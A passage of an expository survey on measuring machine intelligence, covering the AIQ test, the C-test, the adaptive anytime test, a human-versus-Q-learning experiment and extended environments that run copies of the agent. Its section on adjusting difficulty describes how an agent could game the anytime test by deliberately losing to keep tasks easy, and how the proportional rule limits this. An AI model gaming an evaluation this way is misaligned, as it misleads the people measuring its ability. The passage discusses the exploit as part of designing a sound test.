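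A program may take up to 1,000 computation steps per cycle. The machine ends the cycle if the program starts to write more output than the cycle requires, which stops many loops that would otherwise continue. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. Legg and Veness also delete pointless code such as "+-" and discard programs that lack either a read or a write instruction.

The first bit of each program determines whether the machine negates all the rewards, as on Alexander and Hutter's later symmetric machines. An agent that acts at random therefore has an expected AIQ of zero, a baseline that José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had suggested in 2010. The highest achievable score is less clear, because no agent can average 100 when some programs give random rewards.

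### Getting more from each trial

The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. This takes a long time with slow agents, so Legg and Veness used several techniques to reduce the time needed. The simplest was to run trials on several processor cores at once, which they say can easily make the test ten times faster.

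Stratified sampling made the estimation about four times more efficient. This method sorts programs into groups, here by length and by whether they contain certain patterns of symbols, then estimates the average reward in each group and combines these averages using the groups' known probabilities. The tester can then run more trials in the groups where results vary most without biasing the score. For example, suppose two groups are equally likely, and results have a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 40 in the second. With 500 trials in each group, the variance of the estimate is 0.85. With 200 in the first and 800 in the second, it is 0.625. The standard deviations are unknown at the start, so the software estimates them during the test and adjusts the split. When Legg and Veness tested one of their agents, this reduced the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from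 almost 40% to 20% and shifted trials to programs with 20 to 40 symbols.

To compare two agents, the tester can run both on the same programs, a technique called common random numbers. Otherwise one agent might do better only because it got an easier sample. The variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(first score) + Var(second score) − 2 × Cov(first score, second score).

If the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their difference is a fifth of what two independent samples would give. Legg and Veness do not report how much the technique reduces variance, but they consider it particularly important for a designer deciding whether to accept a new version of an agent.

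The last technique, antithetic variates, runs every program twice, once with each value of the first bit. For the random agent the two results largely cancel, so the gain was very large. For the other agents the gain was typically less than a factor of 1.5, presumably because an agent that learns can do well in both versions.

### How the first agents scored

Legg and Veness tested six agents, listed here from the lowest score to the highest after 100,000 cycles:

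| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action at random |
| Freq | Picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations, with occasional random actions |
| Q(0) | Uses Q-learning, which estimates how much reward follows each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions for each reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
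| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

The tests used a machine with five symbols. Each test ran 10,000 samples, except for MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. Every agent except Random was first tuned to find its best settings. The agents ranked in the expected order, which is reassuring, but the result would be stronger if the test had also ranked agents whose order nobody could predict.

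In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower. The order of the simpler ones stayed the same, but MC-AIXI lost its lead. Its model of the world seems to take longer to learn and to raise its score only later, and initial attempts to make it score as well in short trials failed. This is the same problem as with the steady agent and the exploring agent, but here it occurs with real programs.

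Legg and Veness also varied two settings that affect MC-AIXI's power, in trials of 50,000 cycles. Simulating more possible futures before each action consistently raised its AIQ. Increasing its context depth, which limits how large a model it can learn, appeared to stop helping at a depth of 8, though the error bars were too wide to be sure. This may be because deeper models need longer trials.

Another experiment examined whether tiny programs dominate the score. In a sample of 200,000 usable programs, a significant share had 20 symbols or more. If all ten symbols, including the one that ends a program, were equally likely, about one program in eight would have at least 20 symbols before the end symbol. Discarding programs that don't both read and write raises that share.

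However, longer programs don't necessarily behave in more interesting ways. Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, while they couldn't understand many of those with 30. But code that is hard to read can still do something simple. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) sampled programs from a variant of BF to generate sequences, with no agent involved, and only about 1 in 5,000 produced output without a regular pattern.

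### Changing the machine and repeating the test

Legg and Veness tried several changes to the machine. They used 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of five, added cells for the observation, swapped the order of reward and observation in the output, and raised the computation limit. Larger sets of actions and observations slowed learning, but otherwise the results were qualitatively the same.

All these machines run nearly the same language, so their similar results aren't surprising. A machine based on Lisp or on simulated physics would be a much better check. Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had only one data point. They were somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they had tried, since this means they had not picked it for giving sensible results.

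In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016), Ondřej Vadinský of the Prague University of Economics and Business repeated the experiments with new samples of programs. Freq and the Q-learning agents scored within 1.4 points of their original results at every trial length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than in the original after 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower after 100,000, but Vadinský didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it. The agents' ranking by best score was the same as in the original.

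Changing the number of observation cells made little difference, except to MC-AIXI. But changing the number of symbols, and with it the number of available actions, changed the agents' ranking, contrary to the original report. Every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of actions grew, and MC-AIXI's score fell the most. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have been tuned too closely to the five-symbol machine.

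Settings generally had a large effect on AIQ. Vadinský ran MC-AIXI with 840 combinations of settings and divided them into groups. After 100,000 cycles, the average AIQ was about 27 in the worst group and 52 in the best. Agents that planned only one step ahead averaged 40, and those that planned further ahead averaged 49. In the best group, a context depth of 8 did slightly better than 16 or 32, which fits the plateau that Legg and Veness had noticed. An AIQ score therefore describes an agent with particular settings, and comparing two designs fairly requires a large search over the settings of each.

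In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) concluded that the AIQ test seems reliable but is sensitive to its settings and depends on the reference machine. He also found fairly small differences between agents, so the environments may not be complex enough. In a review the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he still judged AIQ the most suitable practical method then available.

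### Later agents

Most of the later AIQ scores come from Vadinský and his students. In *Assessing Policy Optimization agents using Algorithmic IQ test*, Zeman moved the software to Python 3 in 2023 and added two agents that train a neural network to choose actions, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) found that both agents started lower than Q-learning but eventually reached about the same maximum AIQ, and that PPO learned faster than VPG. Software problems may explain part of the gap. The notes to xvado00's *AIQ-POA*, the code for these two agents, describe numerical errors in some environments that noticeably hurt performance under certain settings.

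Replacing the table in Q-learning with a neural network did not help either. Dvořák's *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ* (2024) tested two versions of this approach, called deep Q-learning, and found no significant difference from the plain method. Deep Q-learning is useful mainly when there are too many possible observations for a table, and with five symbols a table is enough. This result supports Vadinský's suspicion that the environments are too simple to distinguish between stronger agents.

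Kurek's *Evaluation of agent SARSA in the algorithmic IQ test* found that SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, scored lower than Q-learning, as he had expected. Marek's *Implementace agenta Dyna-Q do testu algoritmického IQ* added an agent that combines Q-learning with planning. This agent did better with fewer planning steps, whereas MC-AIXI did better with more search, though Marek warns that his evaluation was limited. Dlouhý's *Explorative analysis of the effects of hyperparameters on Q-learning* (2025) compared 945 settings of Q-learning on 10,000 environments. High learning and exploration rates gave a fast start, while lower rates gave better scores later, so even for a single algorithm the best settings depend on the length of the trial.

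These agents are now mainly of historical interest. Q-learning dates from 1989 and PPO from 2017, and there seem to be no published AIQ scores for large language models. One likely reason is the amount of computation required. A test with 10,000 programs and 100,000 cycles each takes a billion actions. This is easy for an agent that looks up numbers in a table, but an agent that runs a large neural network for every action needs far more computation.

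Researchers have instead begun to train models on this kind of program. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) generates training data with a machine similar to BF, extended with single characters for common operations such as clearing a cell. These characters shorten programs that use the operations, which makes those programs more likely to be sampled. A model trained on such data might do well on AIQ partly because its training programs came from nearly the same distribution as the test programs.

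*Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ* (Štipl, 2026), the most recent extension, changes how the test weights its environments. Štipl measured difficulty by the Levin complexity of a solution, which combines the length of a program that solves the task with the logarithm of its running time. Among 5,715 environments, those easier than the median determined 70% of the original score. Štipl's alternative, d-AIQ, gives each of 13 difficulty levels the same weight, which addresses Hibbard's complaint that harder tasks count for less. But difficulty correlated only weakly with the performance of the 14 agents (−0.23), and d-AIQ was significantly better at telling agents apart on only one of the two machines that Štipl used to search for solutions.

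### Sampling games

Random BF programs have little to do with anything people care about. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed sampling games instead. Games come with a natural reward, the score, and usually allow both weak and strong players to make progress. Many also run much faster than real time. The tester would draw games from a game description language, in which every valid text defines a game, and average the agent's results as in AIQ.

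Their measure of complexity includes running time. For a game μ with a description of length l(μ) and an expected running time of τ(μ), it is

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ).

With logarithms to base 2, a game that takes 1,024 times as long to run counts as ten bits more complex. If the game has a fixed opponent, the opponent's program counts towards both terms, so chess against Deep Blue has less weight than chess against a simple program.

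The agent also has a limited time budget and chooses when to switch from a learning phase to an evaluation phase, after which it can't go back. Its score is the average over the games it completes in the evaluation phase. Schaul and colleagues use an average because a total would favour agents that play very fast and at random. They also considered measuring improvement between early and late games, but an agent could exploit that by playing badly at first. This design deals with Hibbard's concern about learning time better than AIQ does, since an agent isn't penalised for exploring for a long time as long as it finishes within the budget.

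The measure still depends on a reference machine, which is now the language used to describe the games. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition and six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. Many randomly drawn games will also be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues point out that these games don't distort the ranking, because all reasonable agents win the trivial ones and all agents lose the impossible ones. But they do make testing slower. If only one game in a hundred separates two agents, the tester has to run about a hundred games to get one useful result. AIQ has the same problem with programs such as ",%.".

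Schaul and colleagues suggested starting from an existing game, such as Super Mario Bros, and varying its enemies, physics and scoring rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) similarly varies Atari games. In Breakout, one agent scored 391 in the normal game and 413 when all the blocks were red, but only 4 when the player and the ball were red. According to Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, the ARC Prize Foundation also designed ARC-AGI-3, a newer test for AI agents, around video games. Neither the Atari test nor ARC-AGI-3 draws its games with probabilities based on description length, so their scores are not estimates of Υ.

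## Testing humans and machines with tasks of graded difficulty

AIQ gives every agent the same random mix of programs, so many trials are too easy or too hard to reveal much about a particular agent. Psychologists avoid this problem by choosing questions of suitable difficulty, usually judging difficulty by how earlier test-takers did. There is no obvious population of machines to try questions out on, so José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe developed tests with difficulty calculated from the task itself.

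### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo's C-test, first published in 1998, consists of letter series like those in an IQ test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give three examples:

| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | adgj | m |
| 12 | aazcyex | g |
| 14 | cabdbccecd | d |

The first series skips two letters each time. The second alternates between a series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that skips one letter each time (a, c, e, g). One rule that fits the third divides it into the blocks cab, dbcc and ecddd. From one block to the next, every letter moves forward one place in the alphabet and the last letter appears one more time.

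The complexities are values of Kt, the Levin complexity that Štipl later used in d-AIQ:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log time(p) : U(p) = x }.

With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that takes a million steps to print x has a total of about 40. A 30-bit program that prints x in 16 steps has a total of 34, so Kt(x) is at most 34. Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once a search has found a total of 34, it can ignore all programs longer than 34 bits and stop any 20-bit program after 2^14 steps, because neither could give a lower total. The search always ends, but the work grows exponentially with complexity.

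A series qualified for the test only if its shortest pattern explained every letter and no other such pattern was of similar complexity. This makes the answer unambiguous. It also reduces the influence of the reference machine, since a small change in complexities can't make another pattern the simplest. As *Tests of Machine Intelligence* points out, the invariance theorem holds for Kt only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time. The simulation then multiplies the running time by at most a constant, which adds only a constant to the logarithm of that time.

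People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test, but this doesn't show that the C-test would work for machines. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a fairly simple program that regularly scored close to the human average of 100 on various IQ tests. It had only about 960 lines of code, according to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012). People who are good at completing series tend to be good at other mental tasks too, but a program written to complete series may be useless at anything else.

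The C-test also doesn't test exploration. The examinee sees the same letters whatever it does, so it never has to choose an action to find something out, or give up a reward now for a larger one later. Legg and Hutter objected in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Hernández-Orallo had already suggested in 2000 that examiners could present the exercises one at a time and reward or penalize each answer.

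### Environments suitable for a short test

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe extended the idea of graded difficulty to interactive environments. They wanted a single test for animals, people and machines, however slow or fast. They called it an anytime test because an examiner could stop it at any time and still get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran.

Their measure of complexity combines the length of an environment's program with its slowest response:

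Ktmax(μ, n) = min { length(p) + log(longest response time of p in the first n cycles) }.

The minimum is over all programs p that produce μ, and the longest response time is over all possible actions. If a 20-bit program never takes more than 1,024 steps to respond, the environment's complexity is at most 30. The limit n is necessary because some environments keep getting slower. Without it, an environment that checks whether each cycle's number is prime would have infinite complexity.

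Ktmax counts the time the environment takes to respond, which can be very different from the time an agent needs to find a good policy. The rules of Go are shorter than those of chess, but that doesn't make Go easier to master. A complex environment can also seem simple to most agents. If its difficult part can be reached only by one particular sequence of 20 choices between two actions, an agent that acts at random has less than one chance in a million of reaching it. Ktmax is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty, and the complexity of a solution, which Štipl uses, is a better one.

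Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also require environments to be balanced. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an agent that acts at random has an expected total of 0. In one of their examples, a robot sees three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty. It then presses one of three buttons, one for each cell. The white ball's button earns 1, the black ball's −1 and the empty cell's 0. The environment picks one of four arrangements at random:

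| Arrangement | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| White, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A robot that presses buttons at random averages 0, while one that always presses the white ball's button earns 1 every time. On a symmetric reference machine, random play also averages 0, but only across an environment and its reversal. In this test it averages 0 within each environment, so a small sample that happens to include environments with high rewards can't raise its average.

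Finally, environments must stay sensitive to the agent's actions. After any sequence of actions, there must be two continuations of at most n actions that lead to different total rewards. An agent may still make a mistake it can't undo, as long as its later actions continue to affect its reward. Many ordinary games fail this requirement. In draughts, for instance, a player can reach a position where every move loses. A tester could fix this by giving more points for losing in 45 moves than for losing in 25.

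This rules out Hutter's pair of environments in which the first action decides every later reward, as well as the "hell" in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. But it still allows milder traps, such as an environment where the first action decides whether all later rewards lie between 0.9 and 1 or between −1 and −0.9. Such an environment can be both balanced and sensitive to actions, even though one mistake ruins the agent's score.

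### Adjusting difficulty and time

In the anytime test, the agent has a limited time τ in each environment, and its result is its average reward per action. As in Schaul and colleagues' test with games, averaging keeps agents from gaining by acting fast and at random. However, an agent that earns 1 or −1 at random will almost certainly have a positive average at some point, and it could then stop acting to keep it.

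Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore count only some of the agent's rewards if it stops early. If its last action comes at time t in a test of length τ, they average the rewards from only the first t/τ of its actions, rounded down. For example, an agent that takes 20 actions in the first 30 seconds of a one-minute test and then stops gets the average of its first 10 rewards. If an agent stops after a lucky streak, the rewards from that streak may no longer count, and the longer it stays idle, the fewer of its rewards are included.

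The test starts at complexity level ξ = 1 with a time limit of one microsecond, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an unused environment with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
2. Let the agent act until the time limit, and record its average reward r.
3. Change the level to ξ × (1 + r/2), and make the time limit 50% longer.

When the examiner stops the test after m environments, the score is the average of the results:

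Score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m) / m.

An examiner who knows something about the agent can choose different starting values. Suppose the test begins at level 8 with a limit of 10 seconds:

| Environment | Level | Time limit | Average reward | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 s | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 s | 0.4 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 22.5 s | −0.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 33.75 s | 0.2 | 9.9 |

If the examiner stops here, after 81 seconds, the score is 0.6/4 = 0.15.

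The level changes in proportion to the reward to discourage cheating. If it moved by a fixed amount, an agent could earn 1 in an easy environment, deliberately lose 0.01 in the next to bring the level back down, and average about 0.5 without facing a hard task. Under the proportional rule, a reward of 1 raises the level by half, and only a reward of −2/3 brings it back. The same strategy then averages 1/6, and it can't continue forever because the agent never gets the same environment twice.

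Hernández-Orallo and Dowe treat the level as extra information and leave it out of the score, which seems a mistake. An agent that stays near one level can't average much more than 0, because a higher average would keep raising the level. So in a long test, agents stuck at level 5 and level 50 could have similar scores. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect any agent with some ability to learn to keep reaching higher levels, because very complex environments contain simple patterns that it can exploit. But they acknowledge that this hasn't been confirmed for Ktmax.

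The starting time limit also gives speed a large influence. The first 35 environments each last less than a second and together take about three seconds, so a person who needs a second to act scores 0 in all of them. After 50 environments, which take 21 minutes, this person's score can be at most 15/50 = 0.3, even with perfect results in the last 15. Raising that maximum to 0.5 would take 70 environments and about seven weeks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recognise that slow agents start with many zeros and that speed matters less the longer the test lasts, but with these settings the influence of speed fades far too slowly for a test of people.

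They also describe a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time. It starts with a single action and allows about 50% more in each new environment. They recommend giving an unknown agent both versions. A low score under the time limit and a high score under the action limit would indicate that the agent is intelligent but slow.

### Whether speed is part of intelligence

Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence, though they say that the efficiency of agents still matters. In Υ, the environment waits for the agent's next action, so an agent that takes a thousand years over each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly.

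Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that ignoring computation time makes intelligent machines seem easier to build than they are, because an exhaustive search that would never finish in practice counts as highly intelligent. They also find it intuitive that a system is more adaptable if it can produce a reasonable action quickly and improve it given more time. But they also mention that psychologists distinguish tests of speed from tests of potential and put intelligence tests in the second group. Many hard problems seem beyond a dull examinee even with unlimited time.

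One could add time pressure to Υ without changing its formula. The agent would send a "no action" symbol while it was thinking, and the environment would continue without waiting. But someone would have to decide how often the agent receives a new observation. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that an interval of a few seconds would suit people, while other agents might need a nanosecond or a thousand years.

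Vaibhav Gavane built speed into the definition of intelligence in *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (2013). His environments can change at every step of the agent's computation, so an agent that thinks for too long may act on outdated information. Slow computation therefore lowers the score without a separate penalty. Gavane proved that some agents come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score, and that an agent's intelligence on this measure depends on how much it can compute in parallel. The score thus partly describes the hardware, which makes it more useful for choosing a robot than for comparing two algorithms.

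Speed can also depend on things that have little to do with thinking. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose slow speech equipment would have severely hindered him in a conventional intelligence test. Their own 2010 test would have hindered him in the same way because it was timed.

A measure could also count resources other than computing time. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. It argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. On this view, an agent that learns a game in ten rounds is more intelligent than one that needs a million, even if it takes longer over each move. Υ already favors fast learning to some extent because it counts reward from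 the first cycle, but it doesn't account for how much an agent knew beforehand.

There seems to be no need to settle this dispute with a single number. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that a test could report ability and speed as two scores, which would let users decide how much speed matters for their purpose.

### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people and to Q-learning, the table-based algorithm that also took the AIQ test. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. This version had no time limits and did not adapt to the examinee, so the experiment tested the environments more than the anytime procedure.

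Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells connected at random. Two characters called Good and Evil moved between the cells, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in cells and Evil left negative ones, which the examinee received by moving to those cells. The examinee could see all the cells but did not know at first which character was which. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80. The whole test took 350 steps, or about 20 minutes for a person.

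Insa-Cabrera and colleagues generated 20 different tests and gave each to one person and to Q-learning. The people saw coloured squares on a screen, with symbols chosen to have no obvious meaning. An arrow pointing up or down showed whether a reward was positive or negative. Q-learning received the same information as data.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
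| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

People did no better than Q-learning, and the small difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the reported statistics runs from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning. A large human advantage on these tasks is therefore unlikely.

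The measure of complexity worked fairly well. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated it by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed, and both people and Q-learning earned lower rewards when the sequence was more complex. The relationship was weaker for people, perhaps because they remembered earlier environments while Q-learning started from scratch in each one. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, also tested Q-learning by itself. Its rewards again fell with complexity, and its results differed from those of a random agent by a reasonable margin. The test gave sensible results for people and for Q-learning separately, but it did not show the gap its designers expected between the two.

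### Why people did no better

One possible reason is that Q-learning was better prepared. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of its settings in 1,000 sessions each, using random environments of various sizes. The people had no such preparation. A longer test might not have helped them, though, because they found some of the more complex patterns very difficult. Q-learning usually needs many steps to learn well, so more time might have increased its lead.

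The environments may also have suited Q-learning. Good and Evil did not react to the examinee, there was almost no randomness, and the nine cells allowed only 9 × 9 × 8 = 648 ways to place the examinee, Good and Evil, few enough for a table. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) adds that people couldn't reuse what they had learned, because the exercises were independent. People are supposed to be much better than simple learning algorithms at building on earlier knowledge.

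In 2011, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the universal distribution itself, not just in these simplifications, because the distribution gives most of the weight to very simple patterns. They argued that even its complex environments rarely involve rich interaction. For example, a long, irregular sequence of moves is complex, but an agent can do little with it except memorise it. They wanted to give more weight to environments where knowledge builds up over time and other agents respond to what the examinee does.

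A study of children and apes cited by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe gives some support to this idea. Young children and chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with the physical world, but the children were better at dealing with others. A test without social tasks could therefore miss much of what distinguishes people. The anYnt project, which was behind these experiments, went on to propose a more realistic "Darwin-Wallace distribution" of environments and to test social intelligence, according to its web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*.

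If designers add social tasks because people do well at them, they are fitting the test to people, which a universal test was meant to avoid. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe have a better argument for including them, which is that intelligent animals evolved among other animals, so other agents make up much of the complexity they face. But this argument depends on how intelligence arose on Earth, and it replaces the universal distribution with an assumption about which environments matter.

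Another explanation is that the test does not measure intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought their tests were not general enough, though they said they could not be certain. They inferred that the result did not reflect the real difference in intelligence between people and Q-learning. They took this result, along with the program that passed IQ tests, as evidence that a test might work for people and for machines separately and still fail to measure both on the same scale.

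However, the result is a problem for the test only if we already know that people are more intelligent in the sense being measured. Legg and Hutter had allowed that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well as people on Υ. Taken at face value, the experiment shows that people and a well-tuned table are about equally good at following a moving target through a small, unfamiliar network in fewer than a hundred steps. That is surprising, but this task is a very small part of the "wide range of environments" in Legg and Hutter's definition. The simplest conclusion is that seven environments of one type are too narrow a sample to support a claim about general intelligence, whether people or the program score higher.

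The project ended in December 2011. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) wrote that definitions and tests based on algorithmic information theory had influenced how researchers understand intelligence, but that few had adopted them in practice.

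## Allowing environments to depend on the agent itself

In every measure so far, an environment's rule μ gives the next percept from the history, which contains the agent's actions but not the policy that produced them. Two agents that act the same way in every situation they reach therefore earn the same reward in every environment, so Υ gives them the same score.

People often respond to what someone would do, not only to what they have done. A shopkeeper may refuse to hire someone who would steal from an unlocked till, even if that person has never been near one. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, let environments react this way by running a copy of the agent. One simple environment gives the copy a made-up history in which it observed o, took action b and observed o again, with no reward either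 time. If the copy would then take action a, the real agent gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it gets nothing, and no more rewards follow in either case.

Suppose one agent always takes action a, and another does the same except that it would take b after one particular made-up history that starts with b. Neither agent ever starts with b, so that history never occurs, and the two agents behave identically in every ordinary environment. But an environment that depends on the agent itself can base rewards on what each agent would do after that history, giving the first agent 1 and the second 0.

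### Extended environments

An extended environment is a rule μ that gives the next percept from both the history and the agent π. The formal definition covers only deterministic agents and environments. The environment is computable if some program gives the right percept when it receives the history and any program for π. The new measure has the same form as Υ:

Υ_ext(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

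The sum covers all computable extended environments in which every computable agent has a total reward between −1 and 1. The measure applies only to computable agents, because the environment must be able to run them. An ordinary environment is an extended environment that ignores π, so Υ_ext also includes ordinary tests.

The tester needs a copy of the agent that can run separately. Rewinding the environment and letting the same agent try again wouldn't have the same effect, because the agent would remember the first attempt and might act differently in the second. Copying is easy for a program but impossible for a person or an animal, so Υ_ext can't be used to measure people and machines on one scale.

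As with Υ, the reference machine can decide which of two agents ranks higher, here even if their actions never differ.

### The tempting button

In one of the examples that Alexander and colleagues constructed, the agent sees a button in a quarter of the turns, chosen pseudo-randomly. When there is a button, pushing it earns 1 and leaving it alone earns −1. When there is no button, the agent's action has no effect. The environment asks instead what the agent would do if there were one:

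| Situation | Agent pushes, or would push | Agent doesn't push, or wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Button (25% of turns) | 1 | −1 |
| No button (75% of turns) | −1 | 1 |
| Average per turn | −0.5 | 0.5 |

When the button is present, pushing it earns a reward and brings no later penalty, yet the best policy is never to push it. This puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a smaller prize behind. Alexander and colleagues point out that extended environments can express a version of Newcomb's problem in which the best strategy is clearly to take only the closed box.

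Four standard learning algorithms were tested for 100,000 turns each, and the test was repeated with five random seeds. Q-learning averaged −0.45 per turn, its neural-network version DQN −0.47, and PPO −0.24. A2C, which trains one network to choose actions and another to predict rewards, averaged −0.50, the same as an agent that pushes every button. All four did worse than an agent that decides by coin toss, which would average 0. They correctly learned that pushing is rewarded when there is a button, but nothing in their design connects this habit with the punishments in the other turns.

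Other environments in the collection ask for stranger behaviour:

| Environment | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Reverse History | Acting as if everything so far had happened in reverse order |
| False Memories | Acting as if some extra turns had come before the real ones |
| Self-Recognition | Judging statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" |
| Incentivize Learning Rate | Acting like a copy of oneself that learns half as fast |

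Some of these environments are impractical to run. In Reverse History, each new turn goes at the beginning of the reversed record, so the environment has to train a new copy of the agent from scratch every time. Over 100,000 turns, that takes about five billion training steps. The formal definition doesn't strictly cover the learning-rate environment. An extended environment must treat two programs alike if they compute the same policy, and programs with different learning rates can do that, for example if both always go left.

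### Ignoring rewards and the reality check

In the environment Ignore Rewards, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it acts as it would have if all its past rewards had been 0, and −1 otherwise. An agent may work this out and deliberately ignore its rewards, but it ignores them only as long as they keep confirming its guess.

A Q-learner has trouble here because its actions depend on past rewards. It keeps departing from what its unrewarded copy would do, and the copy's behaviour changes as the history grows. Alexander and colleagues propose a modification called the reality check, in which the modified agent tests whether it would itself have taken all the actions in its history. If so, it acts as the original agent would; otherwise it repeats its first action forever.

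In a real interaction, the agent chose every past action, so the reality check never changes what the agent does. An agent and its reality-checked version therefore earn the same reward in every ordinary environment. The check affects only the copies of the agent that extended environments run on made-up histories.

Suppose a reality-checked Q-learner starts by going left, and later a reward leads it to go right where its unrewarded copy would have gone left. From the next turn on, the history with all the rewards set to 0 contains an action that the copy would not have taken, so the copy freezes and goes left every time. The environment now rewards left and punishes everything else, which a Q-learner can easily learn. But the check makes no difference in the button environment, because the made-up history there changes only the latest observation, and all the past actions remain ones that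 the agent would have taken.

To test the idea on a less trivial task, Alexander and colleagues combined two of their environments with CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They compare the combination to a game with several joysticks that differ only in colour and all move the cart in the same way. The agent normally earns 1 for each step with the pole upright. In one version, it gets −1 instead if it uses a different joystick from the one it would have used if all past rewards had been 0. The other version used the learning-rate environment. DQN and PPO played 10,000 rounds of each version, with and without the reality check, and the researchers ran the whole experiment ten times. The check significantly improved both algorithms in both versions.

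### What a high score shows

Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent needs self-reflection to do well on average in extended environments. They compare such environments to a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box, which change from game to game. Players may look inside without penalty, so those who look have an advantage. In an extended environment, the agent corresponds to the box, and many of its rewards will seem random if it doesn't consider what it would do in other situations.

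This shows that self-reflection would help, but not that it is necessary. Suppose an agent pushes every button for 1,000 turns, then pushes none for 1,000 turns. Its average reward will be about −0.5 in the first period and 0.5 in the second, so it can discover the best policy by comparing the two, without knowing that a copy of it exists. Trying whole policies takes longer than self-reflection, but Υ_ext can't distinguish an agent that reflects from one that experiments.

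An agent can also succeed because its habits happen to suit the environment. For example, an agent that always goes left gets the maximum score in Ignore Rewards because it ignores rewards everywhere. A symmetric reference machine would correct for this particular case, because an agent that ignores rewards would then score 0 overall, as it does under Υ.

The reality check is a harder case. Alexander and colleagues consider it inherently self-reflective for an agent to look back over a history and ask whether it would really have acted that way. But in the experiments, the modified agents did better because their copies had become easier to predict, not because the agents understood themselves better. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that whether the check raises Υ_ext overall depends on the reference machine, since an environment could punish agents whose copies freeze, but they regard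 such environments as contrived.

Υ_ext measures how well an agent does in an environment that can predict it. It therefore seems wrong to read Υ_ext as a measure of self-reflection, and it isn't quite a measure of intelligence either, since it can give different scores to two agents whose behaviour will never differ. Performance in such environments is useful to know for a program that others can copy and run, and the poor results with the button suggest that ordinary tests reveal little about it.

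### Agents that the environment runs

An extended environment can run a copy of the agent, but it can't damage or reprogram the original. A real program, by contrast, runs on a computer that someone can switch off or hack. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the agent's protection from its environment in stages.

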